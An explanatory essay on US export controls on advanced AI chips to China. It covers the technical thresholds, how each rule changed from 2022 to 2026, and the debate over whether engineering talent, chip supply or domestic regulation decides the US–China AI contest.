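# US chip export controls and China's AI: do engineers or legal frameworks decide who leads?

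## What is being restricted, and what is the argument about?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, along with the tools and memory that factories need to make them. People who build or study AI disagree about whether this works. Some think China's engineers will find a way around any rule, while others think the shortage of chips is the main thing keeping Chinese AI behind. A related dispute is whether America's own AI rules, slow permits and scarce electricity set the country back more than its export controls help it.

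### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To process text or an image, a computer represents it as numbers too, then multiplies and adds these with the parameters. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time, very fast. GPUs were designed for video games, where a chip has to work out the colour of millions of dots for every frame. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, adapted them for scientific computing and then for AI.

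People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, operations or electrical power. It takes a lot of compute to build a model from data (training) and to run the finished model for users or experiments (inference). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

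Training a model that uses a trillion parameters at each step on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's 2024 GB200 chip performs 2,500 trillion operations a second, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US government from the company that develops the Claude models. One such chip, running constantly, would need more than 1,100 years to train the model. Ten thousand would need six weeks, but in practice training takes much longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and supplies data fast enough to keep a chip busy, therefore matters almost as much as the chip. These delays are also why Nvidia now sells whole systems of 72 linked GPUs.

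Inference takes little computing per answer compared with training. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes just under a second of one chip's time, but a billion such answers a day would occupy more than 9,000 chips around the clock, again assuming perfect efficiency. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a thousand tokens. A country short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving the users of its current one.

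The amount of computation used to train AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. Anthropic's submission puts the growth in training compute for notable models at 350 million-fold over 13 years. Chip power doubled about every two years, or roughly ninetyfold over the same period. Most of the remaining growth had to come from using more chips and running them for longer.

### Why one government can restrict the supply

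Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells these machines (Caixin Global, *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge*, 2026), and it delivered 48 in 2025. A handful of South Korean and American firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

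The supply chain narrows to one or a few companies at several points, all of them in the United States or in countries friendly to it. The US government can regulate Nvidia directly, as well as some foreign products that depend on American technology, and it relies on allies for the rest. The Dutch government announced limits on chip-making machines in 2023 and later widened them, measures that observers see as part of American policy towards China, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. American leverage comes from design, tools and alliances that have to be maintained, rather than from factories. By Anthropic's figures, the United States makes only 12% of the world's semiconductors, and other countries make 90% of the most advanced ones.

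### Two public quarrels

On 30 April 2025, in *Securing America's compute advantage*, Anthropic asked the US government to tighten the "Diffusion Rule". The Biden administration had written the rule to ration chip exports worldwide, and it was due to take effect in mid-May. The rule would let buyers in a middle tier of countries get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place many orders just under 1,700. It said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. It also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

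Nvidia's spokesperson responded within two days, calling Anthropic's claims "tall tales" in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025). The spokesperson added that China, "with half of the world's AI researchers", had capable experts at every layer of the technology, and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic replied in a statement to Nolan (2025), quoted in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, that "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company."

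Nvidia's scorn about smuggling now looks misplaced. By the following spring, federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a later policy paper, cites the case. The point about researchers is harder to dismiss, but we can't tell from a headcount what those researchers would do with more or fewer chips.

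Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia had just learned that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules, and took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and buys chips in a tight market, so it stands to gain if Chinese buyers get fewer chips. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, makes its own AI chip. Anthropic also has little Chinese business to lose, because since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf. These interests are a reason to check what each company claims, but they don't show which company is right.

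The other quarrel began in London in November 2025, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." He gave two main reasons, according to Axios's *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025): American states were considering rules that could produce "50 new regulations", and Beijing was subsidising electricity for companies that ran Chinese chips. "Power is free," he said in the interview, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US*. Later that day he issued a softer statement, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". The week before, in Washington, he had said that America was "well ahead today".

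Chinese AI is unlikely to have changed so much in a week, but Nvidia's own prospects had worsened. President Trump had met Xi Jinping and kept the ban on Nvidia's best chips, while Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China is going to win the AI race* put the company's share of the Chinese market at "basically zero" and suggested that this had probably prompted the remark. Huang has valued that market at $50 billion. Nvidia has prospered without it. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in late 2026, double the figure of a year before, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

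In response to Huang's complaint about regulation, Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China ‘Will Win’ the Global AI Race* pointed out that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that the White House had a plan devoted to deregulation. Huang's London remark makes more sense as lobbying than as a forecast.

### Three kinds of law

Huang was lobbying about several kinds of law at once, and the wider debate often mixes them too. Export controls aimed at China limit what Nvidia may sell to buyers there. Domestic AI rules set what a developer in California must test, publish or report. Property law, permits and the courts affect how long a power line takes to build and who can sue to stop it. The writer Dan Wang mostly has this third kind in mind when he contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society". The claim that "legal frameworks hold America back" could refer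 to any of the three, and evidence about one has little bearing on the others.

A view on one of these issues doesn't commit anyone to a view on the others. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a response to a White House strategy of July 2025, supports strict export controls, transparency rules for AI developers and faster construction of data centres. Huang opposes the chip controls, objects to state AI rules and wants more energy production. Anthropic and Huang therefore agree about building and disagree about the rest. Someone else could consistently want tight chip controls and no AI rules.

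### Four positions

The argument that engineering talent can overcome export controls doesn't rest only on Nvidia's headcount. In May 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that chips are one input among several, and that good engineers can write more efficient software, rent computing power abroad and use cheap electricity at home. It also argued that each new restriction gives Chinese buyers a reason to buy Chinese chips, while American firms lose revenue that would have funded their next designs. On this view, the United States leads by selling to the whole world, and a country that restricts its own industry weakens itself. The group concedes that China has not got past every bottleneck, so the dispute becomes one about how long the workarounds will take and whether anything decisive will happen in the meantime.

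Anthropic's *2028* argues the opposite, that compute matters more than talent, though it grants at the outset that Chinese labs have world-class researchers. According to the paper, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a lab with more chips also finds more ways to use them efficiently, and this advantage compounds if AI models do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's earlier submission cites Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his main constraint and said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results.

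Liang's testimony is less clear-cut than it looks. Needing twice the operations for the same result is at least partly due to weaker methods and data, which more chips would offset but not fix. Chinese labs would also have been outspent without any controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital alongside export controls as a cause of the labs' shortage, and compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

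Those who see American regulation as the real handicap point out that chips are useless without electricity. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, reports that Microsoft had GPUs "sitting in inventory" because it could not find enough power for them, and that some American companies were building their own power plants because city grids were so strained. Large data centres are much easier to run in China, where electricity is subsidised and approvals are quicker. Focusing on domestic regulation also has a practical appeal, because Congress and the states can change American law without Dutch, Taiwanese or Chinese agreement. But Microsoft's idle chips are evidence only of a power shortage, while this position also blames AI rules and permits.

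Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks all of this focuses on the wrong thing. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that technologies such as electricity and AI can raise productivity in almost every industry, but make a country powerful only once most of those industries use them. Inventing them first matters much less. He points out that American machinery was not the most sophisticated of the late nineteenth century, yet by 1907 American factories had more than twice the machine horsepower per worker of British or German ones, because technical schools and common standards had spread the skills widely. In a South China Morning Post interview, *China vs. USA* (2026), he adds that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity while the United States spread it furthest, and that even there the gains took four decades to show.

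Ding calls this a "diffusion marathon" rather than an "innovation sprint". In 2024 he thought the United States was well placed to win it. China ranked 83rd in the world on one index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities. He also concluded that cutting China off from AI is unfeasible, because no country can monopolise a foundational technology.

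His history supports the first half of that sentence better than the second, at least if the aim of the controls is delay. A chip shortage also slows diffusion, because every office and factory that uses AI needs chips for inference. Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that his argument concerns long-run economic competition and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

### Which race?

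Much of this disagreement comes from the word "race". Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races. Four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. They think the United States leads narrowly in innovation but is in a far more precarious position in the others. Anthropic talks about staying ahead but objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

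If winning means having the best model, training compute matters a great deal, and selling advanced chips to a Chinese lab helps China. The same sale can count as a gain for America if winning means having the most widely used technology. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that America would be winning if 80% of the world used American technology. By that measure, Nvidia's loss of Chinese customers is a defeat. Wide use at home also depends on things like trained workers and cheap power, and the evidence on which country is ahead in domestic adoption is mixed. Ding finds that American firms are quicker to adopt cloud computing and industrial software, while Kahl and Mitre note that China installs more industrial robots than any other country.

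Military advantage depends on timing. Anthropic expects governments to be able to deploy a new AI capability within weeks, in which case a lead of a few months could matter enormously. The Internet Governance Project finds it hard to imagine that six or nine months would decide a real conflict. Kahl and Mitre give another reason for doubt, which is that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy them slowly. If the Pentagon takes longer to adopt a model than a Chinese lab takes to match it, the lead gives the armed forces little advantage.

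## What do the US chip controls forbid, and how have they changed?

An American company may sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese buyer if BIS grants it a licence. The rules set out which chips need a licence, which buyers and uses trigger the requirement, and how readily officials should grant one. The US government has changed all of these since 2022, sometimes tightening one while loosening another, so a claim that the controls have worked or failed means little unless it specifies the period it covers.

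### How a licence requirement works

An exporter of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that reached customers in 2024, starts with the chip's classification on the federal list of controlled goods. Fast AI chips come under the code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also added paragraphs to nine other codes, so that a server already listed for its encryption, for example, isn't exempt from the chip rules.

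The exporter then works out whether the sale needs a licence. China is a restricted destination because it belongs to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. The rules also consider who owns the buyer, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Some uses also require a licence, such as use in a supercomputer in China.

If a sale needs a licence, BIS and other agencies review the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they will refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case by case" review, they start without that presumption but can still refuse. The H200 has always needed a licence for China, but in January 2026 BIS moved it from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

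Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States, but the US regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Shipping an H200 from Taiwan to Malaysia, or reselling it within Malaysia, can therefore require an American licence. BIS has applied the same reasoning to Chinese designs. In May 2025 it warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Such controls are harder to enforce inside China.

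Export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as a "deemed" export to that person's country. The 2022 licence requirements did not cover deemed exports, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* points out, so they did not stop American companies from employing Chinese chip engineers.

BIS can also change its rules quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and invite comments before they change a rule, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS. It often issues "interim final rules", which take effect first and collect comments afterwards. This speed helps when a company finds a loophole, but it also makes it easy for an administration to reverse itself.

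### Scoring a chip

Since October 2023, the rules have measured a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet times the number of bits in each operation. Chips typically do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the score is usually the same for both.

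A chip's advertised speed can overstate its TPP. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. TPP is based on the speed without the shortcut, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The advertised speed would have given 31,664, well over the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026, even though BIS named the H200 as a chip that falls under that ceiling.

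Nvidia designed the H20 for China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its speed as 296 trillion operations a second and says that the H100 is 6.68 times faster. That ratio fits the H100's 8-bit speed, so the H20 figure is also an 8-bit speed, and its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Anthropic quotes 2,500 trillion operations a second for the GB200, which belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200. That is the 16-bit speed of one Blackwell GPU, and gives a TPP of 2,500 × 16 = 40,000.

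| Chip | TPP | Against the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Against the January 2026 ceilings (TPP 21,000; 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about half | 4,000 | under both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 4,800 | under both |
| Blackwell GPU in a GB200 | 40,000 | 8.3 times | 8,000 | over both |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The January 2026 ceilings determine which of the chips that already need a licence have a chance of approval and which BIS presumes it will refuse.

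A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a designer could split one large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800. The 2023 rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

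The H20 meets none of these criteria. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, so four trillion more operations a second would have put it in the lower band. Its density is 2.9, by TweakTown's figures, against 19.4 for the H100. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip around the regulation.

Yet the H20 is much more capable than its TPP suggests. To write each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 100 times a second, so it could write up to 100 tokens a second for one user. An H200 could write up to 120, even though it calculates 6.7 times as fast. With many users, a chip can use each read for several answers, and the H200's lead grows. Calculation speed matters most for training and memory bandwidth often matters most for inference, so a rule based on TPP alone restricts training far more than inference.

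### From the H800 to the memory ban, 2022 to 2024

The Biden administration issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's military modernisation as the reason, particularly "military-civil fusion", Beijing's strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, goods for Chinese supercomputers and, in a companion part, chip-making.

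A chip needed a licence under this rule only if it both scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The rule included link speed because training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips, which then have to swap results constantly.

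Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the H100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Those links were too slow to meet the rule's link condition, so Nvidia could sell the chip without a licence. Chinese companies therefore got chips with more than three times the A100's score, even though the rule was meant to deny them the A100.

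BIS announced its correction on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The new version dropped the link condition and introduced TPP and density in their current form. The H800, with a TPP of 15,832, was now far over the threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists other changes: exporters had to notify the government before selling certain chips just under the threshold, chips for consumer products got an exemption, and companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they took delivery. The last change was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

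Nvidia then released the H20. Both times, the company complied with the law, and BIS took about a year to restrict the H800 and longer to restrict the H20. But the second workaround reduced performance far more than the first, so I would not count this as evidence that engineers can beat any rule.

In December 2024 BIS targeted what China needs to make its own AI chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) extended US jurisdiction over chip-making equipment from foreign factories, with exemptions for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, and put high-bandwidth memory on the control list for the first time. Huawei can design its own processors but needs this memory for them. The ban applied to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could no longer buy it to put on a Chinese chip but could still buy an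 H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory already attached.

### Two reversals in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, was much broader than earlier rules, which had started with China and added other places where chips might leak. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It also put export controls on the parameters of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

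After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in a press release on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Most of the rule's requirements were due to start two days later. The text stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months.

Policy on the H20 also reversed that year. The chip was freely exportable until April, when the government blocked it by requiring a licence for it and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed, because such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials had evidently noticed that TPP measures neither property. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would hand over 15% of the revenue. BIS did not change any of its published thresholds during those four months.

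### The January 2026 terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A chip must meet both limits, so one with a TPP of 15,000 and bandwidth of 7,000 GB/s would still face a presumption of denial. The bandwidth figure includes memory of every type, wherever it sits, unless the chip's link speed already accounts for it, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory off the package.

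The 25% is an import duty from a separate proclamation that Trump signed around the same time. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it applies to these chips when they enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Case-by-case review is open only to exports from the United States, while shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. To qualify for review, an H200 made in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai therefore has to enter the United States, where it incurs the duty, before going to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose to collect the money through an import duty.

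An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal must test the chips while they are in the country. It can test a sample from each batch. The exporter must also show that the buyer has physical security, screens its customers, and will keep military users from reaching the chips over a network. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer may not share model parameters trained on the chips, including those of renters' models, with anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees.

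Two conditions concern American supply. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, which is hard to promise when customers are queuing. And total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. The count starts at the product's launch, so the allowance grows as long as Americans keep buying.

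This cap rules out the old strategy of designing a chip for China, because a product with no American buyers has an allowance of zero. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A new chip made only for Chinese customers would therefore not qualify, even if it were slower than the H200 and fell under both performance ceilings.

BIS says the policy preserves American leadership because its conditions keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. This is a weaker aim than that of the presumption of denial, which was meant to keep advanced chips out of China. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier. But the policy only let companies apply for licenses, and whether Chinese companies bought the H200 depended on both the US and Chinese governments.

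### Chinese companies outside China

Under the January rule, a company in Beijing could have its application for H200s considered case by case, while its subsidiary in Singapore faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. But many exporters had come to doubt whether such a subsidiary needed a licence at all.

The doubt was an unintended result of how the Diffusion Rule was drafted. BIS had required licences for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide licence requirement. When the administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

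BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the license requirement still applied, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through this gap in the meantime. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had.

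On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected this conclusion to have little practical effect, since the office can't force BIS to enforce anything.

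Even after the guidance, a Chinese company could legally use the best Nvidia chips by renting them. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere, and only the results went to China.

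BIS restricted this in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule doesn't redefine renting as an export. The licence requirement applies only when a chip is exported or transferred, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, whose chips never leave the country.

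"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s or 300 Blackwell GPUs, and less than half the computing power of the 1,700 H100s that the Diffusion Rule allowed without a licence. Even at perfect efficiency, 300 Blackwell GPUs would need nearly four years for the trillion-parameter training run calculated earlier, but they could use the finished model to generate about 32 million thousand-token answers a day. The threshold therefore prevents frontier training while still allowing a modest AI service.

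A Chinese company might try to rent just under the limit in many places, so the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one system. Separate data centres each get their own allowance, which would help with inference but not much with a single large training run.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. But a company that runs a video app may also train language models, and the same chips can do both, so the exemption is reliable only if the data centre knows what its customer is running.

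Existing data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't block chips that have already arrived, so it threatens the operators' future orders instead. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past rentals as contestable, so the operators may well challenge them.

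The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud provider can keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor must apply for a licence. BIS also warned that it might tighten chip access for countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them. Contract chip-makers lost some of the ways they could show that a customer's advanced design was not a restricted AI chip. This change was aimed at Chinese-linked designers who order from factories in third countries.

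The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on model parameters. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The result is closer to the 2023 approach of listing risky countries and buyers than to the Diffusion Rule's attempt to ration chips everywhere. The November rule was still the newest chip rule on 3 December, when Gonzalez (2026) reported on it in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

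## Is China run by engineers and America by lawyers, and does it matter?

Dan Wang would expect licences, thresholds and review policies from a country run by lawyers. Wang, a Canadian analyst who lived in China from 2017 to 2023, published *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* in August 2025. He argues that "America reacted to China's technological rise with a series of legalisms" (quoted in Tyszka-Drozdowski, 2025), including tariffs, investment restrictions and export controls. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping was adding engineers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. The book became a bestseller, and in November 2026 Wang applied its argument to AI.

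### The argument of *Breakneck*

Wang begins with what leaders studied. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping promoted engineers to correct the disorder of Mao's rule. *Empire of Engineers*, an excerpt from the book (Wang, 2025), reports that by 2002 all nine members of the Standing Committee, the Politburo's inner circle, had trained as engineers. Hu Jintao, the party's general secretary, had spent a decade building dams. In a Statecraft interview, *Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics*, Wang said that 47 US senators have law degrees and two have anything resembling an engineering degree. The MIT Faculty Newsletter (2026) counted one engineer in the Senate and ten in the House.

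He then compares what the two countries build. Since 1980 China has built highways twice the length of the American system and a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's. Congress set aside $42 billion for rural broadband in 2021, and four years later the programme had not connected any homes, according to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib. Wang thinks Chinese leaders try to solve almost any problem with another big project, while American lawyers are good at stopping projects.

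American lawyers used to make deals rather than block them. Before the 1960s, Wang told Statecraft, the typical elite lawyer worked on Wall Street and helped railway owners issue bonds. Law students at Yale and Harvard then saw highways built through city neighbourhoods, heavy use of the pesticide DDT and the Vietnam War, and decided that their job was to sue the government.

The third step concerns what Wang calls process knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but can't fully write down. One of his examples is knowing how to store a silicon wafer before it becomes a chip. Someone in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year, work for a rival phone maker the next and then start a drone company, taking this knowledge along each time. China has more than a hundred million manufacturing workers, about eight times as many as the United States.

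Export controls can block the sale of chipmaking machines, but they cannot stop Chinese companies from gaining process knowledge by running their own factories. TSMC and its suppliers currently have the advantage in advanced chips because they have the most practice. If Wang is right, China will probably catch up slowly in chips, and every year of domestic production will help.

The book's fourth step is a warning about leaders who treat people as another engineering problem. Around 1980 a missile scientist, Song Jian, persuaded China's leaders that they could control population as precisely as the path of a missile. The one-child policy followed. Wang cites official statistics of more than 300 million abortions between 1980 and 2013. By 1999, 35% of married women of reproductive age had been sterilised. In 2022 the authorities in Shanghai, a city of 25 million, confined residents to their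 apartment compounds for eight weeks to stop Covid.

Wang blames both policies partly on China's lack of courts and civic groups strong enough to resist them. "China needs lawyers," he writes, and he wants America to recover its ability to build. Summaries that present him as an admirer of the Chinese system omit his criticism of it.

### Why Wang changed his mind about AI

At the end of 2025, Wang wrote in his annual essay, *2025 letter*, that China might do better at AI once computing power was no longer the main bottleneck. He pointed to China's electricity, its many researchers, and a party that "lives for whole-of-society efforts" and could push AI into factories and offices. He also thought American chip sales to China might soon erode the US lead in data centres.

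Wang also writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 12 November 2026) that 84% of Chinese people say they are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving language models alone, though Wang doesn't know whether they are right.

But he no longer expects these strengths to be enough. He writes that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and that the gap is widening. Chinese labs have to rent or smuggle the best chips, while Beijing presses them to buy domestic ones that he thinks are at least a decade from being competitive. The labs' founders know that the state can turn on them. China's economy is weak, with high unemployment, and its main share index had fallen 12% since January, while American shares had risen about 10%.

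Only the first of these reasons looks new. The book already covered the state's treatment of entrepreneurs and the damage from the property slump, and a falling share index is weak evidence about AI. Wang therefore seems to have changed his view mostly because of China's chip shortage, which he attributes to American export controls.

This is in tension with what he told Tyszka-Drozdowski a year earlier, in 2025, when he said that American restrictions had made Chinese companies more committed to self-sufficiency and that concentrating sanctions on the most advanced chips was a mistake. Both views can be true, since a company can commit to domestic chips and still wait ten years for good ones. But during those ten years, one of the "legalisms" is holding back the engineering state. The engineering state can block things too, as Beijing makes the shortage worse by limiting Nvidia purchases.

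Wang hasn't withdrawn his older argument, which always depended on China getting enough chips, but he now thinks getting them will take longer. If Chinese factories improved faster than he expects, or Washington relaxed the controls, his earlier reasons for favouring China would apply again.

### Do leaders' degrees explain what countries build?

China's leaders are no longer mostly engineers. Engineers made up 70% of the Politburo in 2002, 20% in 2017 and 33% in 2022, according to a count by the China analyst Jonathon Sine, cited in Aoqi Wu's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'* in the Made in China Journal. The description of China as run by engineers was most accurate around the time Kaiser Kuo wrote a Time magazine column about the "nerds" running the country (reprinted in Sinica's *Time Capsule*). Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering during the Cultural Revolution, when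 academic standards had collapsed, and his highest degree is in Marxist theory.

Wang answers that the engineers promoted in 2022 have practical experience running rocket and fighter-jet programmes, whereas some of their predecessors never used their degrees. That is a fair point about those individuals, but Wijaya and Jayasuriya link the return of technocrats to Xi's efforts to consolidate his power, which suggests that he picked engineers to carry out a policy he had already chosen.

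China built much of its high-speed rail network while the share of engineers among its leaders fell from 70% to 20%. If leaders' training drove construction, China should have built less in those years. Wang could reply that the older generation's habits outlasted it, but this would make the theory harder to test.

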